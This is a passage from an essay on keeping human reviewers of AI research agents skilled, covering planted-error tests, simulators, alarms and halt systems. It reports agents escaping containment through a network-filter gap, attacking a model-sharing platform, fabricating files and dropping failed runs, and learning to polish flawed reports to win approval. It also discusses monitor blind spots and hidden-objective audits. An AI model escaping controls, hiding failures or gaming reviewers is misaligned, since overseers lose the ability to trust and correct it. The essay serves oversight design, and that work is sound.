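Stricter standards require much more skill. To catch 90% of errors unaided with 5% false alarms, reviewers need a d′ of about 2.93. Squaring this gives 8.56, and subtracting the baseline of 0.25 gives a required skill of 8.31, more than three times what the organisation with the middle checker keeps. If its skill also had to last until new training took effect, as in the four-period example, the organisation would need to start with about 11.4.

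Reviewers could instead flag more work. With false alarms on 20% of sound results, they would need a skill of only 4.26 to catch the same 90% of errors. But someone would have to re-examine those sound results, which might be acceptable for a week but not for a year.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company has to measure its reviewers' skill to use any of this. Gan and Gan suggest doing so by planting errors, such as leaked test data, in research that someone has already verified. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) created such leaks by altering the code of AI-run research projects so that the training set included the test set, and changing the logs to match.

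Suppose a company takes 200 sound analyses and plants a leak in half of them. Without the checker, its reviewers flag 50 of the flawed analyses and 5 of the sound ones. With it, they flag 91 and 5. Colleagues with no special training flag 13 and 5. These results, which roughly match Gan and Gan's middle example, give the company estimates of its baseline, its reviewers' skill and what the checker adds. If the company's standard is to catch 90% of leaks without the checker, its reviewers fall far short, although they look excellent in everyday work with the checker.

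Repeating the test later with new analyses would show how quickly the reviewers' skill fades, but it would take many cases. With 100 flawed analyses and 100 sound ones, the estimate of d′² has a standard error of about 0.8. That is precise enough to show that 2.71 falls short of 8.56, but not to detect the 0.37 that the reviewers would lose in one period without practice or training.

Queen and colleagues did something similar on a very small scale. They planted errors in a machine-learning paper based on an AI agent's research, and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had only the paper and the code, and found one planted error between them. The other four also had the agent's research records and an AI tool for querying those records, and found 3.5 each on average. The tool also helped trace a real leak, in which the agent had downloaded test data despite being told not to.

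With four people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The experiment also tested people only once, so it can't show that relying on the tool weakened anyone's skill. But reviewers who find several errors with such a tool may find almost none when it is unavailable, and their employer won't know this without testing them that way.

Planting errors lets a team measure how well it catches only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A team that finds every leak may still fail to notice that a model has recognised a test, or that a result won't hold for a more capable model. Gan and Gan's calculations apply to a known class of error and assume it is equally common whether or not the checker is working. If agents begin a new kind of research that the checker can't handle and that contains more mistakes, a reserve chosen to minimise expected costs will be too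 small.

The company must also notice when the checker has failed. An outage is obvious, but a checker that no longer suits the agents' work may keep approving papers as usual. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing the checker by itself on new cases drawn from current work. A fall in its d′ means that the company is already relying on its reserve.

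## Remedies that keep people practised

Reviewers who must cope when a checker fails need to have practised without it. Bainbridge saw the same problem in plant operators and suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some employers to find this laughable, and said they would then have to provide simulator practice. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she also wanted training to cover general strategies for diagnosis. Each of these ideas has a counterpart in alignment research, though almost all the evidence for them comes from other kinds of work.

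### Doing the work by hand for part of the time

The operator of the heated tank might switch off the controller for half an hour each morning and hold the temperature at 80 degrees herself. She would practise moving the valve by the right amount and learn how the tank was behaving that day, which she could not learn from a simulator. The plant would keep producing, though probably less steadily.

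Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a brief return to manual control. In a set-up like that of the 1993 experiments on complacency, participants completed three half-hour sessions while an automatic system handled the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. The control groups left the gauges to the automatic system throughout.

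Every group caught few of the system's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterwards.

People don't forget how to read a gauge in 40 minutes, so the manual period probably reduced complacency rather than restoring lost skill. It may have reminded participants that faults happen, or shown them what to look for. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day. The result for the group with a set standard suggests that people whose checking is still good can skip the exercise, which is useful for an employer to know.

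Researchers call this arrangement adaptive automation: people and machines exchange tasks as conditions change. A review by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, although there was little research on it. Hilburn points out that the evidence for better monitoring and better-preserved manual skill comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks. Those tasks are very different from judging research.

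The nearest equivalent for a reviewer is to redo an experiment without agents. Suppose an agent reports that its training method has made a model less sycophantic. The reviewer reads the claim, puts the report away, designs her own test and writes down the result she expects. She then runs the test and compares her result with the agent's.

A researcher who follows the agent's instructions practises running code but repeats any mistake in the design, such as a revealing file name. She can still leave some work to an agent, such as drawing the charts, as long as she chooses the test and interprets the result herself.

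This exercise gives her practice in experimental design, prediction and some debugging, but not in choosing the question, unless she sometimes picks her own. Redoing an experiment that takes one person a few days also won't teach her to judge 200 connected results, or to predict how a more capable model will behave.

The cost in speed is easy to estimate:

lost output = share of time spent on practice × (1 − daily output without agents / daily output with agents)

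If she spends seven of the 65 working days in a quarter on unaided research, and agents normally make her five times as productive, she loses just under 9% of her output. If agents made her 50 times as productive, she would lose between 10 and 11%. The loss can't exceed the share of time she spends practising, however good the agents become. But the number of experiments she gives up grows as the agents improve, and a company racing a competitor may care more about that. Part of the time isn't lost, because her independent result is also a check on the agent's.

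### Simulators for operators and reviewers

Bainbridge thought some skills could be taught without a realistic simulator. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Simple pictures of a control panel are enough for practising some diagnoses, if the fault shows in steady readings and the operator has time to wait for them. Operators need a moving simulation to learn to recognise faults that appear as changes over time, and a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

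Medicine provides good evidence that people can learn from simulators. McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results*, combined 14 studies of 633 learners, nearly all of them junior doctors or medical students. The learners practised skills such as inserting a catheter or stitching in keyhole surgery, repeating the task with feedback, often until they reached a set standard. All 14 studies favoured this training. The average correlation between the type of training and the skill shown afterwards was 0.71, which for two groups of equal size means a gap of about two standard deviations.

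That is a very large effect, but four of the studies only tested people before and after training, with no comparison group. The simulator groups also received intensive practice with feedback, so nobody can tell how much the simulator itself contributed. The studies mostly concern learning a procedure, whereas a reviewer needs to maintain her judgement. McGaghie and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not suit medical decision-making, situation awareness or judgement under pressure.

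A simple simulator for reviewers could be a set of verified analyses in which someone has planted errors. Besides measuring the company's reserve, the set can give reviewers practice, but only if they find out what they missed. For example, a trainer might point out that a score jumped when the agent changed the training data, before it had applied the new method.

A finished report shows only where the project ended up, much as a picture of the control panel shows only one moment. If an agent dropped its unsuccessful runs one by one over a week, the report might contain no trace of it. Reviewers would need to practise on the full record of the work to learn to catch this.

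Bainbridge warned against something similar to slipping planted errors into reviewers' ordinary work without telling them when to expect one. People often proposed keeping monitors alert by giving them more signals to detect, but she thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

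Suppose one in 100 of the agents' real analyses contains a serious error, and the company secretly plants errors in another nine. The reviewers then see ten times as many errors as the agents make. If they don't know about the exercise, they will think the agents are much worse than they are. If they do know, they may assume a real error is another test. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the analysis reaches a safety assessment.

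Separate exercises on old analyses avoid these problems, but the reviewer then knows that she is looking for errors. In her ordinary work, the hard part may be suspecting that there is one. Including many sound analyses helps a little, because she then has to decide whether anything is wrong. Two one-hour cases a week would take 5% of a 40-hour week, plus the time someone needs to prepare them. The exercises would give her no practice at designing experiments.

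An auditing exercise is more like a flight simulator. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is. Developers often train models with an automatic scorer that rates their answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in such scorers. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. The team that didn't find it could only question the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data.

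In the auditing exercise run by Marks and colleagues, investigators had to decide what to suspect, which methods to try and when they had enough evidence. Bainbridge recommended using simulators in much the same way, to give trainees experience of rare events that only the trainer knows about. But Marks and colleagues wanted to find out whether auditing methods work, and did not test whether repeated exercises keep auditors competent.

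These exercises also have gaps. They use flaws that somebody knew how to create, and a model that developed a hidden objective by accident might show it differently. If every model in the exercises has a flaw, auditors learn to keep looking until they find one, so some of the models should be normal. Auditing a model is also different from reviewing research about it, so someone who is good at finding hidden objectives could still miss a statistical error in an agent's paper.

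The effort required depends mostly on how long the audit lasts. If four people spent three days on an audit every quarter, each would lose just under 5% of their working time. Someone would also have to train a new model each time, since people who have already found a flaw can't look for it again.

### Preparing for faults nobody has planted

These exercises contain only errors that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge cites research showing that learning to recognise particular faults does not fully prepare people for unknown faults or teach them which action to take. That may be why practice with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help the pilots that Casner and colleagues tested.

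Her answer is to have people practise solving problems with the information they have, though she doesn't cite an experiment showing that this works. For a reviewer, it could mean learning to ask what else might have produced a result, such as leaked test questions, a badly chosen metric or a model that recognised the test. The question is useful even when the reviewer hasn't seen the error before. A trainer could also give several reviewers a strange result that nobody has explained yet and have them compare how they would investigate it.

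Hollnagel and Dekker criticise the usual remedies more broadly. They argue that human-factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to control variation in what people do, but that few of these remedies would work without that variation. The people who write a procedure or design a tool have to imagine how the work will go. Real conditions always differ somewhat from what they imagined, so workers adjust what they do.

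In one example, anaesthetic teams had new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, they had to rearrange the display before every operation, which meant plugging in and labelling cables, resetting sensors and choosing which readings would appear. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the designers had not provided it. The equipment worked because the staff used it in a way nobody had planned.

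Training can help or hinder this kind of adjustment. Hollnagel and Dekker borrow a comparison from a 1959 critique, which likened training to the bed of Procrustes, the robber in Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit. Training can make people "shorter" by limiting them to what the job specifies, or "longer" by extending what they can do. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed after software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down.

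A company might weaken its reviewers by training them too uniformly. Suppose every reviewer learns the same 12 checks and practises only on errors that those checks catch. Their test scores will rise, but an error outside the list may get past all of them. A team catches more errors when its members make different mistakes, so it would make sense to give reviewers different cases and let them choose their own methods.

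However, Hollnagel and Dekker argue from cases and don't measure how often variation helps or harms. The loss of Air France flight 447 can support either view. Its crew did not apply the official procedure for unreliable airspeed, but 13 other crews apparently didn't either, and they came through safely. The medical trainees learned very well by repeating a procedure until they met a fixed standard. Reviewers could use that kind of drill for tasks where the right action is known, such as stopping a runaway agent or checking for leaked test questions, and practise everything else in more varied ways.

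### Rules that make people practise

Employers can easily postpone practice when they are busy, so some regulators require it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires operators of US power reactors to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the job every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the job. All operators also take an operating test every year.

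A shift in an automated control room may consist mostly of monitoring, so the required shifts might not preserve an operator's manual skills. But the regulations also require operators to practise 27 kinds of manoeuvre and fault, where they apply to the plant. Twelve of these, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, must be practised every year. The rest, including the failure of an automatic control system, must be practised every two years. Operators can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant.

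The *Pilot qualification* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an advanced simulator. Pilots who fall short must make three more, supervised by a check pilot, and one of the take-offs must include a simulated engine failure.

Three landings are a low minimum. The long-haul captains that Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested had averaged more than three landings in the previous month, yet about a quarter of them flew outside the limits for keeping a licence. The pilot rule also does not cover navigation or fault-finding, which gave the pilots that Casner and colleagues studied more trouble than hand flying did. The reactor rules seem better designed because they name specific faults and require a test. Neither regulation gives evidence that its minimum is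 enough.

Regulators have been more hesitant about hand flying on ordinary flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on advice. After an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual flying errors, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual practice in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low.

Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand, though it estimated that they used automation for 90% of the time in flight. The FAA also hadn't found out whether airlines had followed its advice. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know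 how to assess it, beyond listening for the announcements that pilots make to each other.

The auditors also expected pilots to have fewer chances to fly by hand. Airlines were adopting more routes that rely on automated navigation, and they required pilots to use the autopilot at altitudes where aircraft fly with little vertical distance between them. This makes it hard to practise flying by hand at high altitude, which the crew of flight 447 had never trained to do. Practice on real flights can't cover everything pilots may have to take over, so they also need simulators.

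The FAA repeated its advice in May 2017, as Werfelman reported in *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017). The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) then recommended that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying, but this guidance is not binding either. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, found that airline policies still varied widely. Some airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA also only makes recommendations. It is more cautious than the FAA about practising on passenger flights, and wants airlines to use flight data to check whether manual flying leads to larger deviations. Its caution is understandable, because passengers bear the risk if a pilot makes a mistake while practising. In alignment research,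 by contrast, a reviewer can redo most experiments without putting anyone at risk.

An AI company could adapt the reactor rules. Each reviewer might do seven days of unaided research a quarter and take a yearly test on analyses with planted errors. A reviewer who fell short of the seven days might then work for a week under supervision. The company could probably track practice better than the FAA did, because its computers can record when someone uses an agent. But a reviewer could spend the seven days on trivial experiments and still satisfy the rule. Gan and Gan warn that neither hours of training nor the number of approvals a person clicks shows that anyone has learned. The yearly test would therefore matter more than the count of days.

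The practice also has to match each person's job. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where reviewers assess individual papers and area chairs weigh the reviews and help reach decisions. Adding reviewers did not give the conference enough people to make the decisions. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs rose by only 32%, so each had about 14 submissions to handle instead of fewer than 12.

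A company could end up in a similar position if its reviewers all practised finding leaked test questions but none practised combining many uncertain results into a safety assessment. The people who approve those assessments could practise on models the company released years ago. They would read the evidence available at the time, write down how they expect each model to behave, and compare their predictions with what users and researchers later discovered.

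## Remedies that change the machine or the division of work

A company can also change its agents and tools so that it relies less on practised reviewers. Bainbridge wanted plants to have reliable alarms and machines whose faults and decisions were easy to see. She also wanted processes to shut down automatically wherever stopping was cheap.

### Alarms, and alarms on the alarms

Bainbridge says that an operator who has to notice a rare event quickly needs artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". Without it, nobody can find one faulty control loop among hundreds. But when the heated tank goes cold, alarms may also sound on all the equipment that needed warm liquid from it, and the operator can't tell from many flashing red lights where the trouble began. She therefore also recommends some form of alarm analysis to help the operator interpret the alarms.

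AI companies now do something similar. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. The system pages staff if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff don't have to read thousands of alerts, but neither they nor the investigators will see anything the simple detectors miss.

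Testing the checker by itself, as Gan and Gan advise, would also show when such an alarm stops working, and a few planted errors a day would reveal a breakdown quickly. Suppose a checker normally flags nine out of ten planted data leaks, and the company feeds it five a day. If it stops working altogether, it will miss all five, which a working checker would do by chance on only one day in 100,000. If it merely gets worse and catches 70%, the drop will usually be clear within a week. The planted cases go straight to the checker, so they don't make reviewers distrust the agents. However, a checker that has never been able to recognise a certain kind of error will still pass its daily test.

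Bainbridge also worried that operators used to computer-generated displays might lose them in an emergency. She endorsed a 1977 suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel and use the computer to display the detail. The equivalent for a reviewer is being able to open the raw scores and transcripts without going through an AI-written summary. The reviewer would also need to read them in ordinary weeks to know what normal transcripts look like.

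### Faults that are easy to see

An operator can easily notice when a machine breaks down suddenly and completely. The danger is greater when the machine compensates for a growing fault, as the tank's controller does when it keeps opening the steam valve. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to detect such unusual movements. An alarm on the valve would warn the operator while the temperature was still 80 degrees.

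Engineers in Bainbridge's time used lists of what people and machines each did best. One strength listed for people was "graceful degradation", meaning that their performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Bainbridge did not want machines to imitate this. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

Research agents tend to do the opposite, because persistence is much of what makes them useful. Suppose an agent's training run crashes nine times. The agent changes some settings, drops the examples that seem to cause the crashes, completes the tenth run, and reports only that one. The dropped examples may have been the ones the new method handled badly. Agents can also hide failure more directly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task reported unsupported results, replaced sources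 they could not reach, or fabricated files.

A company could count an agent's retries, discarded runs and changed settings, and raise an alarm on any task where the count is unusually high. It could also tell agents to stop when something is missing instead of finding a substitute. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether agents obey by giving them impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file.

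Agents that stop at obstacles interrupt people more often. If agents carry out 2,000 tasks a day and stop in 5% of them, people have to deal with 100 stopped tasks a day. A company might therefore apply the strictest rules only to results that will go into a safety assessment.

This remedy works for faults in how an agent carries out an experiment but does much less for faults in what the agent concludes. When an agent gives a test of scheming a revealing file name, nothing crashes, so there is nothing to retry.

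### Work that a person can follow

Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor the details of a machine's decisions, the machine has to use methods and criteria they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision can't go back through the machine's steps to find where the disagreement begins.

If agents finish 50 experiments a day and reviewers can follow ten, slowing all of the agents' work to the reviewers' pace would cut output by 80%. A company racing a competitor is unlikely to accept that.

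But people don't need to follow how an agent found a result if they can test the result independently. For example, a computer can check a proof, and another team can test whether a method for reducing sycophancy works on a new model.

A safety assessment is different because nobody can safely test its conclusion in practice, so the reader has to rely on the argument. A company could require agents to write the assessment in short steps and name the assumption behind each one. A reader could then see, for example, that ten reassuring papers all depend on the same theory of how models behave. This would take longer, and it would rule out any argument that uses concepts no person has, but these drawbacks seem acceptable for a safety assessment. Bainbridge thought nobody should build a plant whose failures would be unacceptable and too fast to control. Likewise, a developer that can't follow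 the argument for releasing a model can decide not to release it.

An explanation can't replace a method that people can follow. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions, and that explanations can make people trust a system more than they should. An agent could reach a decision one way and clearly describe a different way. To detect this, a reviewer needs to be able to rerun the steps or compare the agent's account with the raw log.

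Very clear explanations might also lead people to learn less. Bainbridge mentions memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they think about its meaning. She wondered whether operators would learn much about a process from a display so good that they could take it in without thinking. She was speculating, but a reviewer who reads only polished summaries could have the same problem.

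### How cheap it is to stop

When an alarm sounds and nobody understands why, the safest response is often to stop. Stopping a single experiment usually causes little disruption, because it can't overheat like a reactor or crash like an aircraft, and it can often resume later from a saved copy. Stopping everything is much more disruptive.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs around the clock and gets 200 alerts a week, each of which stops one job for an hour. It loses 200 of its 168,000 job-hours a week, or about 0.1%. If it stops all 1,000 jobs for 11 days, it loses 264,000 job-hours, about as many as it would lose in 25 years of single-job stops.

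OpenAI has had to stop both a single training run and wider work on its models. In September 2026, it was training an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This was the run that continued long after a person had seen the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown failed and someone eventually stopped the run manually. OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

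OpenAI described the pause and its new safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company said then that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

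One of the new safeguards is a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that this system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But the halt is only the last of three delays:

time the agent keeps running = time to raise the alarm + time to decide + time to halt

In September, the alarm took up to 15 minutes to go off, a person acknowledged it three minutes later, and the run continued for about 150 more minutes, for a total of about 168. If that person had ordered a halt at once and it had taken 35 seconds, the total would have been under 19 minutes. But people may not decide that quickly. OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to show that a high-priority alert was false before they were expected to pause the activity.

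EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has since automated the decision in one case. If a research model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work and alerts security staff. This follows Bainbridge's advice, because a pause does little harm and there is almost never a good reason for the model to be online.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself goes down. A plant can protect a tank in the same way with a steam valve that needs power to stay open and has a spring to close it, so a power cut shuts off the steam. Everyone notices when this kind of safeguard fails, because work stops. However, this covers only the loss of the halting system. A monitor that is running normally but doesn't detect a problem will not stop anything.

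Stopping also can't undo what has already happened. The agent had contacted the chatbot before anyone could intervene. Similarly, by the time a reviewer halts a line of research, other agents may have already built on its results.

### Deciding when to restart

A halt gives people time, but they still have to decide when it is safe to continue. OpenAI said it would restart once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more "red-teaming", in which testers attack the system to look for weaknesses. Testers can confirm fairly easily that one gap is closed by trying the same route again, but it is much harder to judge that no other serious gap remains.

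OpenAI had made this kind of judgement before. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused many of its jobs, strengthened its security and reviewed each paused job before deciding whether it could resume. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that those upgrades proved insufficient. The staff may still have judged well, since nobody can find every gap and their monitoring did detect the September escape. But they missed the gap despite having weeks to think, and a faster way to stop agents would not have helped them find it.

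The pipeline operators in Michigan likewise had no trouble stopping the pumps, but misjudged when to restart them.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which someone who oversees an AI system needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. A system like Control Room provides the power to intervene but not the knowledge to recognise a risk.

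Writing down the reasons for continuing helps somewhat. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that matching their rigor for AI will be difficult. Its safety case for the September run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the model got online, the company could see exactly which assumption had failed, but someone still had to judge whether the revised argument was any better.

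A reviewer may have even less information. Suppose she stops 20 agents because their results look too good, spends a week investigating and finds nothing. Either the results are sound or she doesn't know where to look. If she has lost the judgement to tell which, or never had it, she will probably give in to pressure to restart the agents.

### Leaving the choice to a person

Another approach is partial automation, which automates less of the job. The machine might collect and analyse information while a person decides what to do. For example, the tank's control system could report that scale has probably built up on the coil, and leave the operator to choose between cleaning it, raising the steam pressure and shutting down.

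A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation generally improved performance while the machine worked, but worsened performance and situation awareness when it failed. The harm seemed most likely when the machine went beyond analysing information and chose the action. This fits what Endsley and Kiris found when people could leave decisions to an expert system. It also suggests letting the machine do everything up to choosing the action.

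Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they had looked for the same trade-off among nuclear plant operators and had not found it. Perhaps professional crews cope better because they have long training, colleagues to consult and other instruments to check, while participants in laboratory experiments are often new to the task. The trade-off may also exist in control rooms but be too small for such a study to detect. The rule is therefore less certain than the meta-analysis alone suggests.

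Experienced alignment researchers who work in teams seem more like the professional crews. Newcomers who have never done research without agents may be more like the laboratory participants and probably have more to gain from making the choices themselves.

A person can easily end up with the choice in name only. If an agent recommends adding a new training method to the next model and the reviewer clicks "approve", the agent has in effect chosen. The reviewer does more of the choosing if the agent gives her the results of several methods, including side effects, without recommending one. She then has to decide how much sycophancy is worth removing if the model also gets worse at following instructions.

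Bainbridge also points out that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. A reviewer who no longer reads sample answers, for instance, may find it more difficult to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Bainbridge adds that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as a team whose members are unsure who is responsible for what. People may also change the division of work when they are busy. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Today's reviewers may do the reverse and approve more when they are busy, so a company can't assume that its staff follow the division of work it planned.

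Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science what oversight work they would want. In four workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and look there, or to focus on borderline cases where their judgement made a difference. Some liked to pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors. These are the participants' opinions of their own methods, but they suggest that reviewers will work more willingly if they have real decisions to make.

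### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's requests one after another stop paying attention, lose track of what the agent is doing and, over a longer period, lose the skills they need to judge it.

These are different problems, and the evidence for them is uneven. Much of it comes from people who use AI to do a task, not from people whose job is to oversee it. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found less connectivity between brain areas in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about whether reviewers lose judgement. Oversight can also improve with practice. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who checked a coding agent's work fixed more silent faults in the second round, after learning what they had missed in the first. The claim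 is most convincing for people who only approve work and never find out whether they were right.

Their most original argument is that careless approval could also change the agents, even if developers don't intend it. If developers count an approval as a success in training, an agent that learns to win approval from tired people will seem to be improving. It may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which make people check even less.

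Suppose, for example, that attentive reviewers approve 20% of flawed reports, whether plain or polished, while tired reviewers approve 40% of the plain ones and 70% of the polished ones. Training an agent on the tired reviewers' decisions would give it a strong incentive to polish flawed reports, which training on the attentive reviewers' decisions would not. As the agent polished more of its flawed reports, tired reviewers would approve more of them.

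Bowkis and colleagues argue that training removes the mistakes reviewers can see and leaves those they can't, which could happen even if the reviewers never got worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which the reviewers and the agents also make each other worse. Nobody seems to have observed the whole loop, but parts of it have support, such as research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. Developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which may weaken the loop, though it also means human feedback does less to correct the models.

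Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy. Applied to a reviewer, they might look like this:

| Kind of remedy | What it could mean for a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Before approving a result, she has to answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" |
| Decision design | She judges related work in batches, after software has checked everything that needs no judgement |
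| Behavioural monitoring | The company tracks whether she spends less time on each review while approving just as much, or misses planted errors |
| Training and exercises | She regularly does research without agents |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes compulsory breaks and shares long reviews with colleagues |
| Role design | She has no target for the number of approvals and gains nothing from approving |

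The last two kinds, breaks and rules about who may approve what, work even if the reviewer's judgement has already declined, whereas a searching question helps only if she can still answer it well. Role design may be the hardest for an AI company to adopt, because employees who own shares in the company, including those who review safety, gain from every release.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers has risks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures. If the company checks for reviews that take too little time, a reviewer can leave the report open without reading it.

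The paper answers several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while people using an agent must authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a fair reply for someone who supervises an agent live, but a weaker one for a reviewer with a week to study a finished report.

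Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that using an explanation takes the same abilities that are fading, and that no interface can fix a tiring schedule or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. This seems right, and it also applies to Bainbridge's idea of machines that people can follow, because a reviewer can trace every step of an agent's reasoning without knowing that one is wrong.

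### Committing to a view before seeing the AI's

One of the easiest remedies to adopt from Mitchell and colleagues' list is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar ideas in 2021. Participants chose healthier replacements for ingredients in meals, with suggestions from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. With these designs, people still followed some wrong suggestions, but less often than when they simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced these errors.

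Their dislike matters because people tend not to use tools they find annoying, and companies that sell AI tools have little reason to annoy their customers. But an AI company can make the step compulsory for its own reviewers. A reviewer who resents it can still type the same vague prediction every time. The experiment also used simple choices, so it can't show whether people keep making an honest effort after months of reviewing research.

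A reviewer could use the method in her ordinary work without redoing any experiments. Before opening the results, she would read the question and the design and write down the result she expects and what would make her suspicious. This might take ten minutes, which is reasonable for an important paper but too long for each of the 50 experiments an agent runs in a day.

Committing to a view could also make her too attached to it. A disagreement should only lead to a further check, such as another experiment or a second reviewer who hasn't seen either answer. The company would then have a record of how often she turned out to be right, and could see whether her judgement was getting better or worse.
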